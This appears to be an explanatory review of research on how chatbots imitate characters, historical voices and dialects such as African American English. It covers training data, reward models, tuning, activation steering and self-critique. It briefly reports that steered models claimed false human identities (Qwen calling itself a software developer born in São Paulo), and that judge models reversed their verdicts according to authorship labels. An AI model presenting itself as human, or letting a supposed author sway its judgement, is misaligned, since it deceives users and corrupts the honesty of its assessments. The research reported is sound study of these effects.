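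### What the personality changed

The researchers also interviewed the characters during the replays, and used only the 2,824 choices by characters who still knew their traits and relationships.

| Model | Adherence | Default choice already acceptable | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% |
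| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% |

In about three quarters of the choices, the model would have done something acceptable for the character even without being given the personality. Adherence was therefore high mostly because the model's usual choices already fit the character. When they didn't, five of the models followed the character in 54 to 68 percent of cases, but Gemini did so in only 36 percent.

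Efficacy is a minimum estimate of the personality's effect, because the model without the personality was still given a story that the model with it had helped write. If Sela has spent ten scenes chasing the woman, even a model that isn't given Sela's temperament is likely to continue the chase. The five levels are also broad, so threats from very different people can share a level if they are equally strong.

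When the model's default choice differed from the character's, the default was usually more cautious. It was weaker than the character called for at about one point in six and stronger at one in ten, though the combined figures for all six models are less one-sided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, while the model determines how far the character will go.

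| Level the character calls for | Action matches | Action is weaker | Action is stronger | Default choice matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 67% | 0% | 33% | 59% |
| Hold | 69% | 3% | 28% | 66% |
| Press | 86% | 3% | 11% | 80% |
| Oppose | 85% | 8% | 7% | 70% |
| Cross | 80% | 20% | 0% | 66% |

Characters who should have crossed a line held back a fifth of the time, and more than a third with GPT-5.5. But crossing a line is the strongest action on the scale, so any mismatch there has to be a weaker one. At the other end, characters who should have given way pushed harder in a third of cases. The models' choices seem to tend towards the middle of the scale as well as towards caution. The models also weren't very timid without a personality, since they would have crossed the line in 66 percent of the cases that called for it.

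Knowing a character didn't help chatbots much in making that character's choices. Isolde Varne, from another of the stories, puts her own supremacy above any moral limit. Claude Sonnet 5, playing her, said so in every interview and scored 100 for her traits, but backed down at a moment that called for force. It also backed down when it wasn't given her personality. Across all the characters, interview scores had almost no relation to efficacy, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09. A chatbot that can explain what a ruthless Victorian mill owner believed may still play him as a reasonable man.

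### Flatter stories

The judge also scored each story at five points for mood, plot intensity, warmth of relationships and how close the main conflict was to being settled, all on seven-point scales. All six models' replays averaged lower than the authors' own versions on all four measures.

The biggest difference was in settling the conflict. The authors' versions gained about three points on this scale by the end, while the replays gained less than one. Thirty-nine of the 40 authors resolved the main conflict, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and most often they ended in a standstill. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. The author has her accept, and she is engaged to the man two years later, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses.

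The personalities don't seem to be the cause. When GPT-5.5 replayed the stories without them, the plots were even quieter and the conflicts even less settled.

The authors' versions show that this difference recurs across 40 unrelated plots, but they can't show that a particular replay is wrong, because each story has only one human continuation and could have had many others. An author also knows that the story needs an ending, whereas the models were playing people with no director, and real people often put off difficult decisions. A fairer comparison would have human actors improvise from the same point under the same rules, and some of them might also reach a standstill.

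The researchers didn't try replacing the models that ran the setting, so those models may also have made the stories calmer. The lower mood and warmth came mainly from the Chinese scripts, whose originals end happily.

### What a role adds to a task, and what it costs

Many users ask a chatbot to play a role because they hope for a better answer, as in "give feedback like a professor". Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected such requests from real conversations and wrote each one with and without the role. Both versions had the same task and strict requirements, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points of the scale.

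| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Strict requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

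One request was for a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. When the prompt gave no role, the model produced a general prediction method. When "as a data scientist" was added, the answer also included a warning that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can cause swelling in an injured brain. The answer's score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

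Every model became much worse at following the strict requirements, and longer answers don't explain the decline. The models got worse at meeting requirements about the answer's content than those about its outer format. A program checked whether the requirements were met, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. A model scored depth and procedure, but human raters mostly agreed with it.

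Giving the models a role also made most of them add more details they couldn't support. The average effect was small, at most 2.5 points, and disappeared once Ji and colleagues controlled for answer length. The role seems to make models write more, which gives them more chances to invent something. Of the 321 such failures the researchers examined from the largest Qwen model, a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions.

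The study covers roles such as cardiologist and data scientist, so a dialect or a Victorian voice may have different drawbacks. The fictional characters in *Persistent Personas* also started out worse than the default assistant at general tasks. They gradually caught up during the interviews, but only because they were reverting to the assistant.

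## Why does the assistant's own voice come through?

An imitation can be wrong from the first sentence, or it can begin well and then slip back into the assistant's default voice. These two faults may have different causes. Researchers have looked for the causes in the model's training texts, in the tuning that makes it an assistant, and in the finished model's internal calculations.

### AAE in the training texts

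A model can't learn grammar that hardly appears in its training data, and AAE is rare in the web text used for pre-training. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 public collections, using a program trained on tweets to estimate which documents were in AAE. The highest estimated share was 0.18 percent, in a collection with little filtering. The share was 0.07 percent in C4 (365 million web documents), 0.007 percent in RedPajama, and less than 0.001 percent in a collection limited to educational pages.

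Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics read about a thousand of the C4 documents that the program had labelled as AAE. They found AAE features in fewer than half, and in only 23 percent of the documents labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

The texts that did contain AAE features were often poor examples of everyday speech. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought native speakers were unlikely to have written 51 percent of them. Most of these didn't seem to come from a person. Others came from forum users imitating the dialect ("Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!") or from companies, one of which told its followers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12 percent of the documents labelled as AAE shared phrases with published hip hop lyrics.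 Many rappers are native speakers, but lyrics are a performance, and pre-training doesn't label which texts are songs.

Filtering makes the shortage worse. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters that developers use to remove foreign-language, offensive or low-quality pages, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than standard English. C4's list of banned words also changed the mix of grammatical features. The null copula ("he running") was the most common AAE feature in the collection before that filter and far less common afterwards. Most of the filters were less likely to remove interview transcripts than tweets or lyrics, but the web contains few such transcripts.

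All this fits the errors that Dunlap and McCoy counted in generated AAE, but it doesn't prove what caused them. Deas and colleagues trained no models, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their training texts secret. The best evidence that training texts affect imitation comes from other varieties of English. Further training on national varieties made a small model's Indian and Northern British English more convincing, and Talkie, which was trained on old books, assigned higher probabilities to authentic period answers than its twin trained on web pages did.

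C4 is so large that 0.07 percent of it is still about 280,000 documents. If a model can write a dialect when asked but rarely does so otherwise, a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

### Learning the signs of a group

More text may not help if it is mostly about a group rather than by its members. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman make this argument in *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), using the American words for a fizzy drink. Saying "pop" rather than "soda" is a sign that someone is probably from the Midwest. Once that becomes common knowledge, people who have never been to the Midwest can repeat it. A program that collects such remarks learns what their writers believe about Midwesterners, but nothing about habits that nobody remarks on.

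The remarks can also go out of date. Pittsburghers have a reputation for being unpretentious and fond of sport that goes back to the city's immigrant industrial workers, but many people there now work in health care or higher education. The same way of speaking can mean different things in different situations. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of Asian American high school students who used a "foreign speaker" style both to help their parents understand them and to mock their classmates, and a reader couldn't tell which from the words alone.

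*Culture is Not Trivia* is a position paper without experiments, and it criticizes research that mines online discussions for facts about cultures. A chatbot's pre-training data is broader and includes plenty of text by Midwesterners who write "pop" without thinking about it. But a persona request usually names the group, and people mostly use such names when describing a group from outside. A London shopkeeper writing to his wholesaler in 1884 had no reason to call himself a Victorian. The word "Victorian" may therefore make a model draw on what later writers said about people like him rather than on his letters.

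This would explain the beer and pretzels in GPT-4o-mini's Bavarian. It would also explain why a year, an occupation and a kind of text seem to make a better prompt than "a Victorian", since genuine documents often come with such details. If the argument is right, models should do worst on habits that outsiders never mention. Double modals such as "might could" seem to fit, because all the models Dunlap and McCoy tested underused them in the interviews, but double modals are also rare in writing, which could explain the result instead. A fair test would compare features that are equally common in the training texts but differ in how often people comment on them.

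### How a reward model changes a voice

Tuning might explain why a model would stop using a voice it can produce. Poor examples don't explain this, though they could explain clumsy dialect. After a model has learned from sample dialogues, developers usually train it on preferences. People, or other models, compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which reply would be preferred. It takes a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a single numerical score. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

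A modest difference in score can have a large effect. Developers normally balance the score against a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If two replies differ in score by d, the ideal result of the training is

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers an AAE speaker in standard English nine times for every reply in AAE. If the standard reply scores 2 points higher and β is 1, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 66 to 1, and an AAE reply becomes a rarity. None of the people who compared the replies has to dislike AAE for this to happen. If nearly all the good answers they saw were in standard English, the reward model could learn to reward standard English itself.

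*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. It used rules to convert the texts into AAE. On the AAE versions, all 17 models were worse at picking the better reply, by an average of 4 percentage points, and all gave lower scores than they gave the originals. Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model scored the standard reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

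But the reward models may have been giving low scores to poorly converted AAE. The rules changed spelling as well as grammar, and in one converted reply "upload" became "uploat". In an earlier check, AAE speakers had rated texts converted with the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on about 2,400 texts that people had written in AAE, mostly tweets, paired with standard versions also written by people. Six reward models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. However, reward models are designed to score replies to prompts, and these texts had no prompts. The models are clearly biased against rule-made AAE, but these tests don't establish how large any bias against the real dialect is.

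There is better evidence that scores can change a model's style. For example, a modern judge's scores led the smaller version of Talkie to write listicles.

### Before and after tuning

Tuned models seem to favour standard English even when continuing text in African American English (AAE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six tuned models, with 14 to 70 billion weights, on 17,479 AAE tweets that a modern model had translated into Standard American English. The researchers split both versions of each tweet in two and measured the probability each model gave to the two endings. After an AAE beginning, all six models gave the standard ending a higher probability on average. The preference was strongest with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

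The low probabilities partly reflect odd spellings in the tweets, such as "Hang Upp", which would be unlikely under any model. When the models had to choose between two endings, four of the six chose the standard one more often, between 55 and 70 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1's smaller version chose each equally often, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63 percent of the time. These figures depend on where the researchers cut the tweet. A different cut raised Phi-4's rate of choosing AAE from 40 to 60 percent, perhaps because the mismatched ending no longer fit the text before it.

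The study also included no base models, as researchers call models that have only been pre-trained, so it can't show what tuning contributed. For that, researchers need the same model before and after each stage. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten families of open models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. They wrote 287 requests in standard English and in several other varieties. In one AAE version, a user complains about a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". Its standard twin has "keeps". The measure of matching was

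convergence = (dialect in replies to the AAE request − dialect in replies to its twin) / (dialect in the AAE request − dialect in its twin).

A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. Phrases copied from the request don't count.

The base version of OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.171 for matching British spelling. The score fell to 0.120 after training on sample dialogues and to 0.058 after preference tuning. For AAE, the base version scored only 0.022, which fell close to zero after the first stage of tuning. Tuning therefore made the replies more standard, but the base version used little AAE to begin with. The base models also matched British spelling more than AAE, so the ranking of varieties comes from pre-training.

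A model with a low score may still be able to write AAE. When Kou and colleagues asked the tuned OLMo 2 7B to reply in the user's variety, it used AAE features at 57 percent of the rate in authentic texts, compared with 1 percent by default. So the shortage of AAE in pre-training texts can't be the only reason that chatbots write standard English. The measure doesn't show whether the model put the features in the right places, so much of its AAE could have been caricature. Tuning also seems to remove some varieties less completely than others, since the five commercial chatbots in the study often answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin.

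Kou and colleagues also looked for preferences that might not show in the replies. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and measured how far preference tuning had changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for how probable the replies had been before tuning, tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten model families. But they added this analysis later, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two families.

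Their strongest evidence comes from repeating the preference tuning of the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, with extra pairs in which the better reply was in AAE or Singlish. Adding up to 20,000 such pairs, 14 percent of the total, made no difference to matching on features that the extra pairs didn't teach. With 60,000, or a third of the total, matching rose slightly, by an average of 0.043. But the model also used dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English, and sometimes used several times more Singlish than the user had. A second set of pairs, which also penalised too much dialect and dialect the user hadn't used, raised matching without a detectable increase in dialect in replies to users of standard English. Preference data can therefore change this habit, at least in a small model, but a few good examples aren't enough.

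These tests measure whether a chatbot adapts to its user. A requested persona is different, because the user has asked for the voice.

The default assistant voice also includes familiar ideas and a familiar layout, which tuning affects too. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected short answers to 96 prompts from 105 models. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most popular answer 23 percent of the time, and the version trained on sample dialogues gave it 54 percent of the time. Later training stages changed little. Part of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all. Tuning also made the models settle on an answer that the base models often already favoured. When the researchers took about six popular answers for each prompt, the base models ranked the most popular one first in 56 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent by chance.

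*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also finds that a model's answers to the same prompt become very similar before preference tuning begins, and leaves open whether the sample dialogues cause this or reveal a tendency in the base model. Other studies find a larger role for preference tuning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many continuations a model effectively chose among when writing a story. In OLMo 2 7B, sample dialogues reduced that number by 42 percent and preference tuning by 21 percent. In the 13B version, preference tuning had the larger effect, 26 percent against 15. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared two model families and found that their answers grew closer in meaning during preference tuning, while some differences in headings and opening phrases increased. The assistant's voice may not appear at any single stage.

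*Narrative Flattening* (2026), which followed one family of models through four stages, reports that tuning also reduces the variety of themes, emotions and style in the models' stories. That may partly explain why the replayed stories in ANIMASK were flatter than the originals, but ANIMASK had no base models for comparison.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the thousands of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. A layer's activations for one token can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the change from one point to another is a direction in that space.

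The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to ghost and oracle. They combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as what the model thought of people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in the role, and the researchers discarded those not in the role. They averaged the activations from a middle layer over the remaining answers to get one point for each role, or two if a model often played it both fully and partly. They did the same for answers in the model's default voice.

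Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then found the direction along which the roles differed most, then the next, and so on. In all three models, bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at one end of the first direction, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, within 3 percent of the full range. On the other main directions, it was much nearer the middle. In Qwen, the pirate was among the five roles least similar to the default assistant.

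Lu and colleagues calculated the axis by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the default assistant's point. They could then add a multiple of the axis to a model's activations while it was writing, which is called steering. This is an experiment rather than a comparison, because it changes only the position along the axis and keeps the prompt and the weights the same.

Researchers tested steering models away from the assistant persona in 50 roles close to it, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, models often kept their own identity in these roles. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. As an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steered further, the debugger called itself C-17 and talked about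 praying to "the god of the code". Gemma rarely took on a human identity and more often presented itself as an invented machine, while Llama took on human and machine identities about equally often. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

So position along the axis affects how fully a model takes on a role. But moving away from the assistant didn't make the role more accurate. A real debugger doesn't talk like C-17, for example. Weakening the assistant's voice in the 1884 shopkeeper might produce a more committed performance with the same mistakes about viruses and "thou". Lu and colleagues didn't measure dialect grammar or period style.

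The axis seems to exist before a model is tuned to be an assistant. When the researchers used it to steer the base versions of Gemma and a slightly earlier Llama towards the assistant's end, completions of "My job is to" described more people with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. They also found almost the same main directions in base Gemma as in the tuned version, although they had the base model process answers that the tuned version had written, which may have made the two look more alike. Tuning probably didn't create the assistant's character from nothing. These results fit Marks and colleagues' account, in which tuning selects and refines a character the model could already produce.

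*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applied the same technique to dialect. The researchers compared activations for 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard texts, averaged the differences and added the result at four layers. The six models then chose the AAE ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often after an AAE beginning. Three native speakers on the research team, who didn't know which continuations were steered, judged the steered version the better match for the dialect 73 percent of the time and the ordinary version 10 percent. They found exaggerated AAE in 5 percent of the steered continuations and 35 percent of the ordinary ones. The models could evidently write better AAE than they normally did. Nobody has tested whether this dialect direction overlaps with the Assistant Axis.

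### How the causes could work together

Suppose the customer in the invented shop of 1884 asks about her son's cough. The shopkeeper says "'tis" because the word "Victorian" in the prompt leads the chatbot to use the signs of the period that later writers use. But tuning has made the chatbot much more likely to give careful, standard, well-organised advice than to pitch a bottled remedy. The question also makes such advice more likely, because it is a practical request for help, the kind an assistant usually answers.

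That last influence may matter more than it seems. Lu and colleagues held long conversations with their models without assigning them a role, and found that the latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis well. Practical questions and requests for editing kept the model near the assistant end, while requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. This could explain why characters in *Persistent Personas* faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when an interviewer asked about the character. However, the models in *Persistent Personas* had been assigned roles, and nobody measured their position on the axis.

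Some of these steps have better experimental support than others. Steering changes how fully a model takes on a role, and preference data changed how closely one small model matched its user's dialect. Comparisons of successive versions show that tuning makes replies more standard, but they don't show which part of the training data is responsible. The shortage of everyday AAE and the argument about signs are consistent with the errors, but no experiment supports them. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* attributes the errors to how dialects are represented in both pre-training and tuning data, but tests neither.

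The link between tuning and a character's cautious choices is also untested. Researchers could test it by giving the base and tuned versions of one model the same character and the same long conversation. If the base version turned into a polite adviser too, tuning couldn't be the main cause. A fair comparison would be hard, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to set up the character as a story or transcript for it to continue.

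## Can a model recognise the faults in its own imitation?

A chatbot that could recognise a bad imitation might be able to correct its own. People usually understand more of a language than they can produce. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites research on more than 100,000 children, in which comprehension typically developed earlier than speech and went further. Language models may have a similar gap between ability and output, since steering got them to write better African American English than they did by default.

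### Finding AAE in a conversation

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two smaller, cheaper models from 2025, on recognition and writing, using the same conversations for both. They ran Gemini with and without reasoning. The conversations were 100 excerpts from the interview collection that Dunlap and McCoy also used. They chose interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the interviewee, because people often speak more formally to strangers. Each excerpt had five turns (uninterrupted stretches of speech by one person).

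A linguist marked five grammatical features in the excerpts: habitual "be", the null copula, negative concord, a verb without its "-s" ("when he come down here"), and "is" or "was" with a plural subject ("what they was doing"). The models then had to decide, one feature at a time, whether an excerpt contained it, and quote the relevant words.

Precision is the share of the flagged excerpts that really contain the feature. Recall is the share of the excerpts with the feature that the model finds. The F1 score combines them and is high only when both are high:

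F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Thirty excerpts contained a null copula. In one test, Gemini with reasoning flagged 50 excerpts, including all 30, for a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75.

The researchers tested each model twice, once with a fixed prompt and once with a prompt the model had written after being told that it was flagging too much. The table gives averages over the five features. The last row shows results for a small program that Masis and colleagues had trained on the same interview collection.

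| Detector | Precision, own prompt | Recall, own prompt | F1, own prompt | F1, fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Masis program (no prompt) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | – |

Without reasoning, the models found most of the features but raised many false alarms. With the fixed prompt, fewer than a quarter of the excerpts they flagged for a missing "-s" were missing it. They seldom invented evidence and more often misread real speech, for example by treating "we was" as a missing verb.

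The 0.91 is slightly inflated, because the researchers had already seen the false alarms on these excerpts when they asked for stricter prompts. A single linguist also supplied the correct answers, and De Timmerman and colleagues had no AAE speakers to check them. Even so, Gemini with reasoning could clearly recognise most of the dialect's grammar in ordinary talk.

### Continuing the same conversation

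The researchers then had each model write the next turn of every excerpt 50 times. The prompt summarised what the real speaker said next, and asked the model to phrase it the way that speaker "would naturally say it". It did not mention AAE or dialect.

The Masis program found at least one of the five features in 14 percent of the real turns, compared with 7.5 percent of turns by GPT-4.1 mini and 7.1 percent by Gemini without reasoning. Gemini with reasoning, the best detector, used the least AAE, with at least one feature in 5.0 percent of its turns.

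This result shows that these models seldom pick up a speaker's dialect spontaneously, even after five turns of it. It doesn't show that Gemini can't write AAE, because nobody asked it to. In a handful of excerpts, the models used the features in 46 to 49 of their 50 attempts. Kou and colleagues likewise found that a small model hardly used AAE by default but used a good deal of it when asked.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The 14 percent comes from only 100 real turns, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent. The Masis program misses about three cases in ten. It was also trained on this interview collection, so it may be better at spotting features in real turns than in generated ones, which would exaggerate the gap.

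It is also unclear why reasoning lowered the figure. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason mainly from mathematics, logic and code, which are written in standard language. When they left the amount of reasoning about the next turn up to Gemini, it did none, so they had to set an amount. An ordinary user would probably have got a figure closer to the 7.1 percent.

The same linguist compared 200 pairs of generated turns and preferred GPT-4.1 mini's to either Gemini version's more than 70 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. However, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the longest turns, and the linguist usually preferred the longer turn. The linguist also did not speak AAE, so these preferences can't show which model's AAE was more natural.

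*TELEVAL* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, found a similar gap in Chinese. Every model was much worse at replying in the user's dialect without being told to than at understanding it. Some understood the dialect but replied in Mandarin.

When Oh and colleagues asked models to name the variety of English in a conversation, even the leading ones averaged only about 70 percent, as they had when picking replies. None reached 40 percent for Canadian English, which they tended to label American. They also tended to mistake Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. A model that can't identify a variety is unlikely to detect when its imitation drifts into a similar one. Recognising a variety and writing in it may be linked, because training models to write replies in these varieties also made them better at identifying them.

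### Rejecting its own answers

Underwood and colleagues tested this more directly with period prose. They took the answers in Chronologic that had scored below 50 out of 100, paired each with the authentic answer, and had the model that wrote the weak answer choose between the two. The reasoning models picked the authentic answer 71 to 84 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

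Research from 2024 had found the opposite, that models were better at generating text than at understanding it. Underwood and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Imitating the past may be unusual in being much easier to criticise than to do, or reasoning may have changed the balance between generating and understanding.

The test was easier than real self-criticism in two ways. It used only answers that had already scored poorly, so it doesn't show whether the models would have left their good answers alone. The models were also given the authentic answer for comparison. A chatbot that has just written a paragraph as an engineer of 1861 has no real engineer's paragraph to compare it with, and human experts also found single passages hard to judge.

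### Four sentences about sleeves

A model can sometimes reject an imitation and explain what is wrong with it. Claude Opus 5 did both with the imitation of an 1871 fashion note described earlier. In an informal experiment, Underwood and colleagues gave it that imitation and three other sentences. They told it that two of the four came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s and that the others were impostors, written by a language model or taken from another period, and asked it to identify the impostors and give its reasons.

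| Sentence | Where it came from | Main reasons Opus 5 gave |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeves that widen toward the elbow and end in a lace frill | A language model | It names no fabric and no type of sleeve |
| A ragged shirt that looked "as if it never could have been whole and white" | The magazine, 1871 | The phrasing is odd in a way that models avoid |
| A dress of blue pique with linen braid | The magazine, 1871 | It names every material, and "waist" for "bodice" is American |
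| A yellow pelisse (a long coat) of "gros de Naples" silk | A text from another period | The names of the coat and the silk were out of date by the 1870s |

Opus 5 got all four right. Someone picking two sentences at random would find both impostors one time in six.

Opus 5 also noticed that the sleeve in the false sentence is unlikely, calling it "the average of two decades rather than either". It widens like a pagoda sleeve, which was open at the end, but has a frill at the wrist like a cuffed sleeve.

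Most readers would struggle to produce these criticisms. A writer could act on them by choosing one kind of sleeve, naming its cloth and cutting the praise at the end. But nobody asked Opus 5 to rewrite the sentence, and Underwood and colleagues don't name the model that wrote it, so Opus 5 may not have been criticising its own writing. They also call such explanations "slightly theatrical". A model can reach a correct verdict and then give reasons that had little to do with it.

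### When the author's name decides

An experiment that included two Cockney stories gives more cause for doubt. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models, tested in 2025, chose which of the two versions better matched the named style. Some pairs had no authors' names, some had the correct names and some had the names swapped.

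Wright's Cockney relies on respelling, such as "ve" for "the". GPT-4's uses slang such as "geezer" and "knickers in a twist" in almost standard spelling. When the versions carried the correct names, the models chose GPT-4's in 9 of 39 trials. When the names were swapped, they chose it in 35 of 39, a rise of 66.7 percentage points. Swapping the names shifted people's choices by 11.6 points.

The models' reasons also reversed when the labels were swapped. Mistral Medium 3 criticised GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was correctly labelled, but called it "more natural and less forced" when it was labelled as human. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent" before the swap, while Qwen 2.5 72B called her version "caricatured" after it.

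Either opinion of Wright's spelling is defensible, because writers have no agreed way to spell Cockney. But the text was the same both times, so a model's description of a dialect as forced may depend on the supposed author.

Cockney was one of the two most extreme cases. Across all 30 styles, swapping the labels shifted the models' judgements by an average of 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. The 39 trials were three runs of each of the 13 models. Only about 30 people judged each style under each set of labels, so their 11.6-point shift for Cockney could be chance, but their average across all the styles is reliable.

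Haverals and Martin also compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one model discussed the same two texts, once with the correct names and once with the names swapped. The model changed its choice in about a third of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether a voice was natural, they favoured different texts on that point about a quarter of the time. For clarity, this happened only 9 percent of the time.

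The name attached to a text could even lead models to overlook a fault that is easy to count. GPT-4's attempt at a style that forbids the letter "e" contained nine of them. The models chose it 29 percent of the time when it was labelled as GPT-4's and 64 percent of the time when it was labelled as a human's. GPT-4o mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". A model that misses nine e's could also miss a grammatical error such as "thou hath".

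When a chatbot reviews its own draft, the draft is usually in its context as its own reply. This works much like a label naming the author, so the chatbot might find fault with a good line because an AI wrote it. The options in Chronologic's multiple-choice test didn't name their authors, so labels can't explain why the models rejected their own weak answers there. When asking a model for its opinion of an imitation, it would be better to present the imitation the same way, without a name and next to a real text.

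### Does revision improve a voice?

A user can ask a chatbot to write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) traces the method to Self-Refine, a 2023 system in which one model did all three jobs. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on a dialect. Underwood and colleagues think a model's ability to diagnose its own flaws might help it improve its period prose, but they didn't test this.

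The nearest test is about the style of individual people. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, had three small models write abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts in the manner of particular users. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads four of the user's texts and fills in a form with 28 aspects of style, such as sentence length and habitual sign-offs, quoting evidence for each.
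2. It writes a draft with the four texts in front of it.
3. It revises the draft to fit the form, and scores the result from 1 to 5 on vocabulary, sentence structure, tone, organisation and layout.
4. It revises again, beginning with whatever scored lowest.

A judge model then compared the results with what the user had written. Across nine comparisons, covering three models and three kinds of text, the final version matched the user's style better than the first draft in five, equally well in one and worse in three. The average gain was about 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The largest was 0.22, for DeepSeek's product reviews, and nearly all of it came from layout. The scores are rough because the judge, GPT-5.4 nano, is a small model and was also one of the three writers, but they give little reason to expect much from revision alone.

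In two of the three cases, the models improved far more when Patel and colleagues let them see the user's real text while revising. They improved partly by copying. Of DeepSeek's revised abstracts, 57 percent contained an eight-word sequence found in the real abstract but nowhere else in the prompt, compared with 13 percent of its first drafts. In the ordinary revisions, the models evidently lacked information about the target. A chatbot revising its imitation of a Victorian shopkeeper also lacks it, unless the user supplies some real letters.

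When the models had only the completed form describing the user's style, without the four sample texts, their writing was less similar to the user's in all 27 comparisons of wording. This suggests that including a real letter in the prompt would help more with the shopkeeper than a list of rules about 1884, although GPT-4o's writing sounded no older with twenty period passages than with one.

Working from an existing draft may also make it harder to reach the target voice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited text from a language model until it sounded more like their own. The edited text moved towards the style of their unaided writing but stayed closer to the model's, even though they knew the target voice better than any chatbot could.

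Criticism can make an imitation of a dialect worse if the critic's rules are wrong. Oh and colleagues found that an earlier project had used a model to write guidelines for converting standard English into dialect. One example turned "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum". The rule was about verb tense, but the example also dropped "yesterday", so models that followed it began deleting expressions of time. Native speakers had to help rewrite the guidelines.

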